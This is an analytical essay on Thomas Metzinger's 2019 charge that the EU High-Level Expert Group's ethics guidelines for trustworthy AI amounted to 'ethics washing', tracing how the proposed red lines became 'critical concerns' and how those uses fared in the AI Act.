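# Thomas Metzinger's charge of "ethics washing" against the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI

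## The expert group, its guidelines and Metzinger's essay

In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called the European Union's new ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence a case of "ethics washing", or ethical debate in place of regulation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had commissioned the guidelines from a panel of outside experts, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). Metzinger was a member of that panel and had signed the text.

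### The group and its task

In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy with three parts: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. Two months later it set up the AI HLEG, with 52 members from 28 countries. They included philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists from universities, representatives of consumer groups and trade unions, and people from companies that build or use AI. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives a detailed insider's account. Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group at the Commission and has a stake in its reputation, so her account is more useful for dates and procedures than for judging whether the criticism was fair.

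The Commission wanted two documents from the group. The ethics guidelines were for practitioners, meaning people and organisations that develop or deploy AI. The Policy and Investment Recommendations were for EU institutions and member states, and advice on new law belonged in them. The recommendations came out on 26 June 2019, some eleven weeks after Metzinger's essay, so his charge of ethics washing came when he could judge only half of the group's assignment.

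The group first met on 28 June 2018 and had to produce a draft of the guidelines by the end of the year and a final version by March 2019. Smuha calls this timetable very short for such a large group with two reports to write, and says that members also complained about it. The group published the draft on 18 December 2018, and more than 500 people and organisations commented on it over six weeks. The final guidelines followed on 8 April 2019, after nine meetings. The European Commission later extended the group's mandate by a year, to July 2020.

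Under its rules of procedure, the group worked by consensus and could vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. A notice on the first page of the guidelines states that members do not necessarily agree with every statement, so a signature meant support for the document as a whole. Metzinger therefore had a formal way to dissent but took his objections to a newspaper instead. That doesn't make the objections wrong, but it fits the essay's view that the guidelines were worth having.

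### What the guidelines contain

The group defined "trustworthy AI" as lawful, ethical and robust. It included robustness because a system can do harm even when everyone behind it means well. The group concentrated on ethics and robustness and left most of the law to other documents.

The text moves from the abstract to the concrete in three chapters. The first draws four principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from human rights law more broadly: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system reaches its results). In the second chapter the group turned these into seven requirements:

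- human oversight, with people able to make their own informed decisions
- robustness, so that systems are safe, accurate and hard to attack
- respect for privacy and careful data governance
- transparency about how a system works and what its limits are
- fair treatment of different groups, without discrimination
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability, with redress when something goes wrong

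The third chapter is an assessment list, a long set of questions for organisations to ask about their own systems, such as whether they have carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Companies and others tested the list until 1 December 2019, and the group presented a final version in July 2020, which the European Commission describes as a self-assessment checklist. The guidelines end with examples of beneficial uses and of "critical concerns". The concerns include covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons, none of which the group declared off limits.

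The guidelines are not binding, so a company that ignores them breaks no law by doing so, although many of the principles overlap with laws it must obey anyway. Smuha thinks critics were wrong to blame the group for this, because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidance and expert groups have no power to make binding rules. She is right about the group, but the complaint still applies to the Commission, which chose the format.

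### The essay

Metzinger was professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz, known mainly for work on consciousness and the self. He represented the 850 universities of the European University Association in the AI HLEG, according to the contributor note to *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, a later newspaper article he wrote with Coeckelbergh, another member of the group.

Metzinger's *Ethics washing made in Europe* appeared in Der Tagesspiegel, a Berlin daily, with a German version whose title means "Ethics washing machines made in Europe". It was out by Tuesday 9 April 2019, the day after the guidelines, because Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recommended it to readers on that day. (The newspaper's introduction to the essay puts the release of the guidelines on the Tuesday as well. Metzinger's own text has Monday, which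 is correct.)

Metzinger opens the essay with what he presents as good news, that Europe has just taken the lead in the global debate on AI ethics. He calls the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but still considers them the best text in the world on the subject and says the United States and China have nothing comparable. He describes their legal grounding in European fundamental values as "excellent" and the first selection of abstract principles as "at least acceptable". These two parts make up most of the guidelines' first chapter.

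Metzinger says the normative substance "has been destroyed" in three areas, namely long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. He criticises the guidelines as a whole more harshly in the extracts reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. There he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and says they cover hard problems such as explainability with rhetoric, violate elementary principles of rationality, and pretend to knowledge that nobody has. The last charge is unclear. It makes most sense as a point about long-term risk, since leaving out a danger amounts to confidently forecasting that it won't arrive, but this reading is a guess.

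Smuha's account confirms that the group disagreed about long-term risks, but suggests that the split was not simply between industry and the ethicists. The members argued about artificial general intelligence (machines able to learn any intellectual task that a human can) and artificial moral agents (systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them) until the last hour of the last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserve assessment, but they disagreed on whether these two things were such risks. Smuha says that on the most controversial points, including general intelligence, the dividing lines often did not follow the stakeholder groups.

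Lack of time may partly explain the missing case studies. The group had planned to test the assessment list on a few use cases before releasing it, but according to Smuha it ran out of time. She does not say whether these were the same case studies that Metzinger missed. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who was not a member, shares Metzinger's disappointment and reports that the two of them worked on passages for the guidelines that never reached the final version. His account is evidence that someone rejected material, but he co-wrote that material.

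The essay's title refers to Metzinger's accusation that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time, distract the public and hold off effective regulation. His main example is the loss of the group's "red lines", uses of AI that nobody may pursue whatever the benefit. He looks to the new Commission, due to take office later in 2019, to draw such lines. In his view, the responsibility fell to Europe because America under Donald Trump had discredited itself morally and China, already far ahead in the mass surveillance of its own citizens, was not an acceptable source of serious ethics. He ends by urging universities and civil society to "recapture the process" from industry, and warns that the chance to control the future of AI even partially would be gone within a few years.

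Metzinger repeated and widened the charge outside the essay. He also praised the guidelines to AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated decision-making, in much the same terms as in the essay. Its *No red lines* quotes him calling them the "most substantial document we have on the planet so far" on the subject. His warning that big technology firms fund academic research on AI ethics to create an illusion of action appears in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (18 April 2019).

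### Is "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense?

The philosophical core of the essay is a short passage against the guidelines' central notion. Metzinger calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.
2. AI systems are machines, not humans.
3. So no AI system can be trustworthy, and the phrase "trustworthy AI" attributes to machines a property that they cannot have.
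4. An untrustworthy company or government that owns good, robust AI will behave unethically more effectively.
5. So talk of trustworthy AI is in reality about developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

The step to 3 is valid, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the claim that only humans can be trustworthy. The usual defence distinguishes trust from reliance. People rely on a bridge, and its collapse may kill them, but it cannot betray them because it never made a commitment. To trust someone is to count on their goodwill or sense of obligation, and a machine that has neither can only be reliable or unreliable. On this view, the guidelines should have been about reliable AI and trustworthy companies.

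Metzinger restricts trustworthiness to humans, but in the next sentence he writes of an untrustworthy corporation or government. The natural reply is that organisations can be trustworthy because they consist of people who make commitments and answer for them. But an AI system in use also comes with people who design, sell, run and answer for it. If trustworthiness can extend from people to a company, it is not obvious why it cannot also extend to a company together with its software.

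The AI HLEG gave more or less this answer. Smuha reports that commenters on the draft had already objected that trust exists only between persons, and that the group added a paragraph in response. The group wrote there that "the system in its overall context" may or may not engender trust, and that the aim covers "the trustworthiness of all actors and processes" in the system's social and technical setting, over its whole life cycle. The final text therefore applies trustworthiness to the people around the machine as well. A dishonest firm with excellent software would fail the definition, which answers the worry in step 4, at least on paper.

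The paragraph the group added does not fully answer the conceptual objection. It says that the aim concerns "not only" the trustworthiness of the AI system itself, which implies that the system has some trustworthiness of its own. A sympathetic reader will take this as loose wording for reliability. Metzinger published his essay after the paragraph was added, and evidently did not think it made the phrase "trustworthy AI" acceptable.

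Step 5 is the weakest part of the argument, because neither the grammar of "trustworthy" nor the danger of good tools in bad hands shows what the guidelines were for. There is some other evidence for it. In its draft of December 2018, the European Commission's AI HLEG wrote of using ethics "as inspiration to develop a unique brand of AI" and of positioning Europe as a leader in the field, so the commercial purpose was stated openly. But a text can both serve a market and restrain it, as food safety rules do, and Metzinger needs the stronger claim that the market was the real purpose and the ethics was only for show.

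Metzinger seems to have softened on this. In an interview with the academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), more than two years after the essay, he called the basic European idea "goldrichtig" ("exactly right"). He explained that ethically trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point against American and Chinese products, and suggested combining "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" with the EU's climate programme. He may have been speaking loosely, as people do in interviews, and borrowing the official slogan. Still, he was now recommending the marketing strategy for which his essay had criticised the guidelines.

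In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) reject the view that the term "Trustworthy AI" is nonsensical, though they do not discuss Metzinger. They call it an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word whose meaning stays open so that groups with conflicting demands can rally behind it. Their example is "sustainability", which unites people who want green growth with people who want less growth. "Trustworthy AI" does the same for lawyers, ethicists and companies. A company can read it as a call for robust products, and an ethicist can read it as a call for moral restraint. Metzinger treats this vagueness as a defect, but Stamboliev and Christiaens think no coalition could have formed without it.

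They do not find the coalition an equal one. In their reading industry holds "hegemony", meaning that one partner's outlook passes for the outlook of all, and they offer three kinds of textual evidence:

- The group assumed that AI development goes ahead, and brought in ethics afterwards to limit the damage, like a fire extinguisher.
- The group's section on tensions covers clashes between one ethical principle and another, and omits clashes between ethics and profit. Stamboliev and Christiaens give the case of Amazon's hiring algorithm, which was biased against women: there fairness conflicted with cheap screening of CVs.
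- The questions in the assessment list address a "you" who can only be an owner or manager.

The assessment list is the best of this evidence because anyone can check its wording. It also shows a gap in the group's reply to Metzinger. The definition covers the company's trustworthiness, but the company itself carries out the assessment. Smuha points out that the guidelines say that if nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". Stamboliev and Christiaens therefore go too far when they write that whether to pursue an AI project at all was excluded from discussion from the start. They also divide the group into camps in a way that oversimplifies the reality Smuha describes.

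They are somewhat more hopeful than the essay about how much the ethics is worth. They argue that companies need the ethicists' approval, which gives the ethicists bargaining power. Metzinger thought in 2019 that he was already seeing ethics used as mere decoration, but they treat this as a possible future, which they call "assimilation". They want ethicists to prevent it by breaking with the consensus and fighting openly for their own meaning of "trustworthy", which would keep the phrase that Metzinger wanted to discard.

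## Red lines: what was proposed, what was published and who changed it

Metzinger's main evidence for ethics washing is that the red lines disappeared. "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document," he told AlgorithmWatch, and he blamed the group's industry members. The evidence that the red lines disappeared is much better than the evidence that industry members were responsible.

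### What a red line is

A red line is a use of AI that nobody may pursue, however large the benefit. If a red line rules out scoring all citizens on their moral conduct, a government may not do it even if it can show that the scoring would reduce crime, and nobody has to estimate by how much. Most ethical principles, including privacy, can give way to a good enough reason. If privacy were the only objection, the government could justify the scoring by showing that crime would fall far enough and that no less intrusive method would do the same.

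The AI HLEG's published label, "critical concern", is weaker than a red line and less specific than a principle. Developers can tell from it that a use is worrying and needs care, but not whether the use is acceptable or how much benefit would justify it.

A real red line describes the forbidden act in terms that people can check without weighing benefits against harms. A ban on "disproportionate" scoring sounds absolute but doesn't meet this standard, because somebody has to do that weighing to decide whether the scoring is disproportionate.

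The case for red lines is strongest when the people weighing a project's risks and benefits also profit from it, which is normal under the guidelines because companies assess their own systems. The case against them is that the same technology often has defensible uses. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that automatic identification can help detect fraud, money laundering and terrorist financing, and that even autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage. The group added that its understanding of the rules might change. But a carefully worded red line could let a bank check a customer's identity and still forbid the police to scan a crowd, so these examples are mostly reasons to draw red lines narrowly.

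Red lines in voluntary guidelines would have carried no penalty, so they would not have stopped a determined company. But they would have put the 52 experts' position on record, and Metzinger thought the example would have mattered. He compared it to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in an interview for a May 2019 WIRED article, still available as the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*.

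### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

According to Metzinger, the group initially gave the job of defining the red lines to him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando. They organised several workshops and settled on a number of restricted areas, of which AlgorithmWatch names four:

- research on autonomous weapons
- citizen scoring of the kind found in China
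- automated identification of individuals by facial recognition
- AI systems that operate in disguise, so that people do not know they are dealing with a machine

Bergmann, one of the two people who drew up the list, worked for Zalando, which complicates any simple account of industry against ethics. It doesn't follow that Zalando wanted red lines, or that Bergmann fought for them later.

The red lines appeared in a draft. The law firm Freshfields, which had taken part in the group's workshops, compared a leaked early version with the one the group published in December 2018 and found that the heading and the force of the passage had both changed.

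| Text | Heading | Status of the uses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, before 18 December 2018 (described by Freshfields) | "Red Lines for the application of AI" | They "should not happen on EU-territory" |
| Published draft, 18 December 2018 | "Critical concerns raised by AI" | They may conflict with rights and principles; members disagree about how far they raise concerns |
| Final guidelines, 8 April 2019 | Examples of "critical concerns" | They raise serious worries, but the group declares none of them off limits |

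The label "red lines" had therefore gone almost four months before Metzinger's essay, and anyone who read the December draft could see "critical concerns" in its place. AlgorithmWatch contrasts the red lines with the final version, so a reader could easily conclude that industry removed them at the last moment. The group asked the public for advice on the December passage because its members "did not reach agreement on the extent" to which these areas raise concerns. They disagreed about more than the name, since some members evidently doubted that all of these uses were as worrying as the text suggested.

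All four of the areas that AlgorithmWatch lists appear in the published draft as critical concerns, which supports Metzinger's account of what he and Bergmann had proposed. The group had not weakened them all equally:

- **Covert systems.** The group wrote that a human "always has to know" whether the other party is a machine, which is a red line in all but name. Two sentences later it settled for people being "able to request and validate" this.
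- **Autonomous weapons.** The group did not call for a ban in its own words, but it backed the European Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018. In that resolution the Parliament urged talks on a treaty to prohibit such weapons, so the group supported a red line here by reference.
- **Identification.** The draft has a default assumption that people have not consented to automatic identification. Where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly warrants it, the group speaks of "strong concerns".
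- **Citizen scoring.** General moral scoring by public authorities "endangers" freedom and autonomy, "especially" when it is disproportionate or has no clear and legitimate purpose. This is the kind of wording that lets the weighing back in.

### Did anything non-negotiable remain?

Five pages before that soft passage on scoring, in the same draft, the group had written: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The sentence is in a paragraph on citizens' rights, away from the disputed list. It forbids a specific use without exception, so it is a red line, even though the group no longer used the term. The two passages are inconsistent. This is speculation, but different members may have written them, or the people who softened the list may have overlooked the earlier page.

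The sentence is missing from the final guidelines. In the corresponding paragraph the group wrote only that AI could harm citizens' rights and that these need safeguarding. In its discussion of critical concerns, it accepted scoring where this is clearly justified and the measures are proportionate and fair. This change is the strongest support for Metzinger's complaint, because it replaced a flat prohibition on something governments might do with a balancing test. The change came between December and April, after the quarrel over the label, and AlgorithmWatch's interviews with Metzinger and other members do not mention it.

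The text on trade-offs, by contrast, became stricter. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group wrote that when principles clash, "there is no set way to deal with such trade-offs". It suggested going back to the underlying rights and having an ethics expert at hand. In the final version, the group declared that certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may balance them against other goods. It also included the rule Smuha points to against going ahead without an ethically acceptable trade-off.

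Metzinger's claim that no non-negotiable principles remained is wrong if taken literally, and his remark in the WIRED article that "everything is up for negotiation" also goes too far. He could fairly have said that no non-negotiable *uses* remained, which is the more important loss in practice. The absolute status of dignity settles a case only once somebody has decided that a particular system violates dignity, and people will disagree about that. For example, they may disagree about whether software that rates job applicants' facial expressions violates their dignity. Under the guidelines, the company that wants to use the software decides. A red line around that use would have taken the decision away from the company.

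Fanny Hidvegi, a member of the group, was European policy manager at Access Now, a digital rights organisation that approached the problem through human rights. In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, she and her colleague Daniel Leufer worry that companies can dismiss a breach of an ethical principle as collateral damage, whereas human rights must be respected in all circumstances. The claim about human rights is too strong, because European law allows proportionate limits on most rights, including privacy and free expression. Hidvegi and Leufer also urged the Commission to set Europe's red lines, so they evidently did not think the group's sentence about absolute rights was enough.

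### Who removed the red lines?

Metzinger says in the essay that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, gently asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could come out of the document. He says many industry representatives, and other members who wanted a more positive text, then insisted on removing "red lines" as well.

Metzinger is the only source for the chair's request. Even if he remembers it perfectly, the request proves little, because a chair who needs 52 people to agree will naturally ask the author of a disputed phrase to give it up. More importantly, Metzinger's own account includes people outside industry among those who wanted the red lines removed, a detail that is easy to miss in the essay's general attack on industry.

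Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was also a member of the expert group, and she supports the central part of Metzinger's account. She told AlgorithmWatch that industry participants had been keen to play down the risks of AI. She named in particular Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl made sure that the term "red lines" was removed.

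Two members reported pressure from industry, but only Pachl attributed the result to Bonefeld-Dahl. Neither was a neutral observer. Metzinger had lost a text he had worked on for months. Pachl was about to draft the group's policy recommendations with Bonefeld-Dahl and expected a difficult negotiation, with DigitalEurope seeing little need for stricter laws. Their involvement is no reason to think that either made anything up, but it does make a third account desirable. Hidvegi only partly provides one. She and Leufer write that the group's composition gave "out-sized influence to industry concerns", but they do not say who removed the red lines.

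Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to AlgorithmWatch. In the WIRED article that the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted, she said that the group's work had been balanced and had not tilted toward industry, and that the aim was to avoid misuse of AI without stopping "European innovation and welfare". This responds to the charge that the outcome was unfair, but it leaves open whether she had pressed for the deletion, since she could have done so and still thought the result balanced.

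The best documentary evidence of what industry wanted is Microsoft's public comment on the December draft. Microsoft had no seat in the group but took part through DigitalEurope. In the comment, Cornelia Kutterer, the company's senior director for EU government affairs, wrote that the group had "taken the right approach in choosing to cast these as 'concerns'" instead of red lines.

Microsoft's comment cannot have caused the change, because the company was responding to a draft that no longer contained the label. The consultation ran until 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). At most, the comment helped to keep the red lines from coming back. It is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anybody's memory of a meeting. It shows that a large technology company noticed the difference between the two labels and said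 publicly which one it preferred. It would be surprising if DigitalEurope had argued for the opposite inside the group, although the comment does not show what Bonefeld-Dahl said there.

Industry members probably pushed for the deletion, and their pressure probably mattered. The evidence does not show that they acted alone or that the group would otherwise have kept the red lines. The group's consensus procedure may explain part of the outcome. Even a minority could oppose a passage effectively by making clear that they would not accept it, and the easiest way to reach agreement was then to weaken or drop it. Supporters of the red lines could also have refused to accept a text without them, but in the end they all signed.

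### The section on long-term risks

The dispute over long-term risks is harder to fit into Metzinger's story, because the people who reportedly forced the deletion were academics.

In the December draft, the High-Level Expert Group gave these risks a subsection of their own, with a separate warning that it had been "highly controversial" among the members. It named three possible developments, and explained in footnotes why each would matter:

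- **Artificial consciousness**, meaning AI systems with subjective experience. If they could suffer, people might create suffering on a large scale, and some systems might need rights of their own. The group noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already pursuing this goal.
- **Artificial moral agents**, which could make it hard to keep responsibility in human hands.
- **Self-improving general intelligence**, meaning a system that can develop more powerful successors without supervision. Its goals might drift away from human values during the process, even if the designers had built those values in carefully.

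The case for including them was the standard argument from risk assessment that a very small chance of enormous harm can deserve more attention than a likely but minor harm. Critics can object that the probabilities are too uncertain for such a calculation, or that speculative dangers draw attention away from present ones. The draft partly addresses the first objection by recommending research to reduce the uncertainty. The draft does not propose forbidding any of the three, so the subsection was never strictly a red line, and its fate is weak evidence of whether the group would tolerate prohibitions.

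According to AlgorithmWatch, the AI ethics academic Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns stayed in. AlgorithmWatch does not say who told it about the threats. Metzinger is the most likely source, since he is the member it cites on this section, so the story may well rest on one witness who was on the losing side. Smuha confirms that there was a long quarrel, but not that anyone threatened to leave.

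Floridi had his own reasons to object to the passage. He had argued against fears of superintelligent machines in the magazine Aeon in 2016, two years before the group existed. That is a simpler explanation than industry influence, which a reader might suspect because AlgorithmWatch mentions in passing that he had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board.

The final guidelines still have a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, although AlgorithmWatch also reports that the section disappeared "completely", apart from a footnote. In that paragraph, the group says that these concerns call for regular assessment because they are uncertain and could have a high impact. The group removed the three developments and the explanations of what could go wrong from the main text. It names artificial consciousness, moral agents and general intelligence only in a footnote, where it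 says that some people see them as examples of long-term concerns and many others consider them unrealistic.

In the extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced, Metzinger overstates the loss in the same way when he says that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". His other claim, that the normative substance at this level "has been destroyed", is closer to what happened. The final text mentions long-term concerns but describes what they might be only in a footnote, which does not explain why anyone worries about them.

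The argument over this passage seems to have gone on longer than the one over the red-line label. Haggstrom says he and Metzinger worked on the guidelines, without success, during the last part of the group's work, months after "critical concerns" had replaced "red lines". He doesn't say which passages they wrote, but given his interest in the long-term future of AI, they may well have concerned these risks. If so, Metzinger was still trying to strengthen the section when other members were trying to remove it.

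## Ethics washing: what the charge means and whether the guidelines delayed law

Metzinger uses "ethics washing" to describe an ethical debate's effect on legislation, so the loss of the red lines does not by itself make the guidelines a case of it. An expert group's text could delay a law or help prepare for one, whether or not it contains red lines.

### What the term means

Metzinger presented his definition at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, three weeks before the essay. On his slides, he defined ethics washing as "organizing and cultivating ethical debates" in order to delay, postpone, avoid, deter from or substitute for policy making or regulation. Underneath, he wrote that the situation called for binding, enforceable rules with full democratic legitimacy.

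The term "ethics washing" was in use before Metzinger adopted it. Wagner (2018) used it in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* and credited Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, a month before the AI HLEG first met. Wagner argued that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation", an easy option for policymakers who were unable or unwilling to pass laws.

One of Wagner's examples is the European Commission's plan for ethics guidelines, which had only been announced at the time. The Commission wanted to derive them from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already law, and Wagner asks why it did not call for those rights to be implemented instead. Once the Commission treats them as ethics, they become "potential" rights that nobody can claim in court. The Commission had also hinted at stricter regulation without saying when it would act.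 Wagner infers that companies would have to violate the principles often and publicly before the principles became binding. The argument is a little unfair, because the Charter mainly binds public authorities, so guidance for companies would not just repeat it. But Wagner is right that a threat to regulate puts little pressure on companies if nobody knows what would trigger it.

Wagner also offers six tests for telling serious ("thick") ethical frameworks from thin ones. The guidelines do reasonably well on outside participation, since hundreds of people commented on the draft, and on justifying their list of values, since the group took its principles from the Charter. They do badly on independent oversight, because companies assess themselves, and on giving reasons for decisions, because the group never explained publicly why it removed the red lines. The last two tests require that ethics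 not replace rights and that a framework state what happens when its commitments conflict with existing legal rules. The guidelines pass the first of these on paper, and the group left most of the second to other documents.

A framework can fail such tests without being ethics washing. Several of Metzinger's complaints, such as the one about explainability, are about weak ethics and could be true of a text that nobody ever uses to oppose a law. Honest compromise differs from both weak ethics and ethics washing. People give up things they want in order to agree on a text, as Metzinger did when he signed. Compromise becomes ethics washing when somebody organises or uses it to hold off legislation.

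The slides also define "ethics shopping" as moving the development and use of AI to regions with lower ethical standards, a definition taken from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an EU advisory body. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, uses the phrase for choosing whichever of the 70 or more sets of AI principles published in the previous two years fits what a company is already doing. He presents the guidelines as a remedy, because anyone in the EU can now adopt one public standard instead of looking for a convenient one.

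Floridi divides what most people call ethics washing into two practices. "Bluewashing" is making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. "Ethics lobbying" is exploiting digital ethics "to delay, revise, replace, or avoid good and necessary legislation", which is almost Metzinger's definition. The words "good and necessary" make the charge harder to prove, since the accuser has to show that the law was worth having. That requirement seems right, because there is nothing wrong with using an ethical argument to stop a bad law.

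Common usage has since moved towards bluewashing. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, apply "ethics-washing" to cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", with no mention of legislation. They found that only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website used the word "ethics" or a variant, while words like "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. A company could presumably delay a law just as well by talking about safety, so its vocabulary is a poor guide to whether it is ethics washing in Metzinger's sense.

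### Intent or effect?

The words "in order to" in Metzinger's definition make ethics washing a matter of intent, so a company that sponsors an ethics debate to stop a law is guilty of it even if the law passes on time. One can also read the charge as being about effects. A sincere committee might take up so much of officials' attention that a law passes two years late, which would leave the people it was meant to protect without protection for just as long as a deliberate delay would.

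Christoph Lütge, who headed a new AI ethics centre in Munich that Facebook had given $7.5 million, argued in Times Higher Education that the outcome is what counts for ethics, even if one questions a company's motives. Metzinger had said that nobody believed the donation was sincere. Lütge's standard is more useful for deciding whether to set up another expert group, though intent matters more for deciding whether anyone deserves blame. His standard is also convenient for him, because a centre receives a gift years before the outcomes appear.

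As applied to the guidelines, the charge has three premises:

1. Somebody organised an ethical debate about AI.
2. The debate delayed, avoided or replaced binding rules.
3. The guidelines were the means of doing this and, on the stricter reading, somebody intended them to be.

The first claim is true, but the European Commission organised the debate and industry joined it. Metzinger's essay is mostly about industry. His wider charge still covers this case, since he told AlgorithmWatch that politicians, too, sometimes cultivate ethics as a substitute for regulation.

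### Did the debate delay anything?

The best evidence for the second premise comes near the end of the AlgorithmWatch article. The group was supposed to discuss legislation for its second report, the policy recommendations, but in November 2018 it interrupted that discussion for fear that the guidelines would not be ready in time. Work on an ethics text thus displaced work on law. AlgorithmWatch adds that the interruption suited DigitalEurope and its member companies.

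The delay was short, though. A timetable presented with Metzinger's slides shows the group returning to the recommendations at its meeting on 18 and 19 March 2019 and working on them again in April. The recommendations still came out in June, the deadline AlgorithmWatch had reported. Having less time may have made the group's report worse, but the report was only advisory, and there is no sign that the Commission was waiting for it before drafting a law.

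The Commission also had no public plan for an AI law that the guidelines could have delayed. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the first public hint of one was a few cryptic sentences in a Commission paper for a summit in Sibiu, Romania, on 9 May 2019, a month after the guidelines were published. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, then announced legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI. The Commission published a White Paper setting out options for a law in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021.

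The Commission proposed a law two years after the guidelines, and the first prohibitions took effect only in February 2025. The guidelines caused delay only if the Commission would have moved faster without them, and the White Paper is evidence that it would not have. The Commission published the White Paper while the group was still revising its assessment list, which was not finished until July 2020. If the Commission had wanted to use ethics to stall, that unfinished work would have been an excellent excuse to wait. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained that the White Paper was "too soon" and that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge that the ethics process was a device for slowing down regulation.

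The guidelines could still have *replaced* law if the Commission had cited them as sufficient. The group stated in the text that the guidelines do not replace regulation. But a body engaged in ethics washing would probably include the same disclaimer, so the group's next actions are better evidence.

### The recommendations of June 2019

The same group called for legislation in its second report. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose founders include members of the group, summarised the report in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The summary's list of highlights begins with a ban on "AI enabled mass scale scoring of individuals" and includes a risk-based approach to new regulation, with precaution for especially risky systems. JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) reports that the group also proposed requiring whoever deploys an AI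 system to disclose that it is not human.

The group was softer on surveillance. It called a pervasive surveillance system "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2019), which is close to a tautology. It asked governments to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance and from "unjustified" biometric tracking, so a government that considers its tracking justified could continue. It wanted clear and strict rules for national security, according to Smart Cities Dive, and recommended monitoring and restricting lethal autonomous weapons.

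The phrase "red lines" also returned in the group's policy recommendations. Hasselbalch (2019), in *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*, points to recommendation 29.3, which proposes a dialogue with affected people and organisations "to define red lines" and refers to possible prohibition. (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mistakenly write that industry pressure removed the term from the policy recommendations, confusing them with the guidelines.) Hasselbalch, a member of the group and co-founder of the think tank DataEthics, rejects the charge of ethics washing. In her view, the group had only retitled the dangerous uses in the guidelines, and those uses needed policy and law more than a label. That description is too generous, given that the final guidelines accept some citizen scoring. But her account supports a simple explanation for the difference between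 the two documents. Members who resisted prohibitions in voluntary guidance may have been able to accept one in a document meant for legislators.

Access Now, the organisation of group member Hidvegi, applauded the call to ban scoring but objected that the recommendations aimed above all to get as much AI into use as quickly as possible. This is a serious criticism of the group's priorities, but it isn't evidence of ethics washing, because a body can want both more AI and more law.

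The third premise is therefore weak for the group as a whole, though it may be stronger for individual members. DigitalEurope was unenthusiastic about stricter laws, which gave it a motive to keep the ethics vague, but this does not prove that it planned to do so.

### The four red lines in the AI Act

The AI Act is the most direct test of whether ethics replaced law. The legislators treated each of Metzinger and Bergmann's four red lines differently.

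| Proposed red line | AI Act, as of December 2026 | What the Act still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Prohibition, for companies as well as public authorities, if the score leads to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment | Scores whose consequences are proportionate and stay in the context the data came from |
| Identification by facial recognition | Prohibition with exceptions, covering live remote identification by police in public spaces | Live searches for certain victims, for suspects of serious crimes and to avert grave threats; searches of recorded footage, under conditions |
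| AI systems in disguise | Duty to disclose | No notice where the machine is obvious, or for some systems used in criminal investigations |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Exclusion from scope | Everything, as far as this law is concerned |

The Act forbids social scoring that leads to bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the data. It separately forbids treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to the behaviour. The first rule comes close to a red line, but the second requires the weighing that a red line is supposed to exclude. Suppose a city scores families to find children at risk. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the Commission would count this as out of context if the score used irrelevant facts such as the parents' divorce or a missed doctor's appointment. They also show that "context" can be read broadly, since credit card records and welfare payments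 might share a context because both involve money. Their criticism concerned the 2021 draft, which covered only public authorities. The final Act also covers companies, so in this respect it goes beyond the state scoring that Metzinger had in mind.

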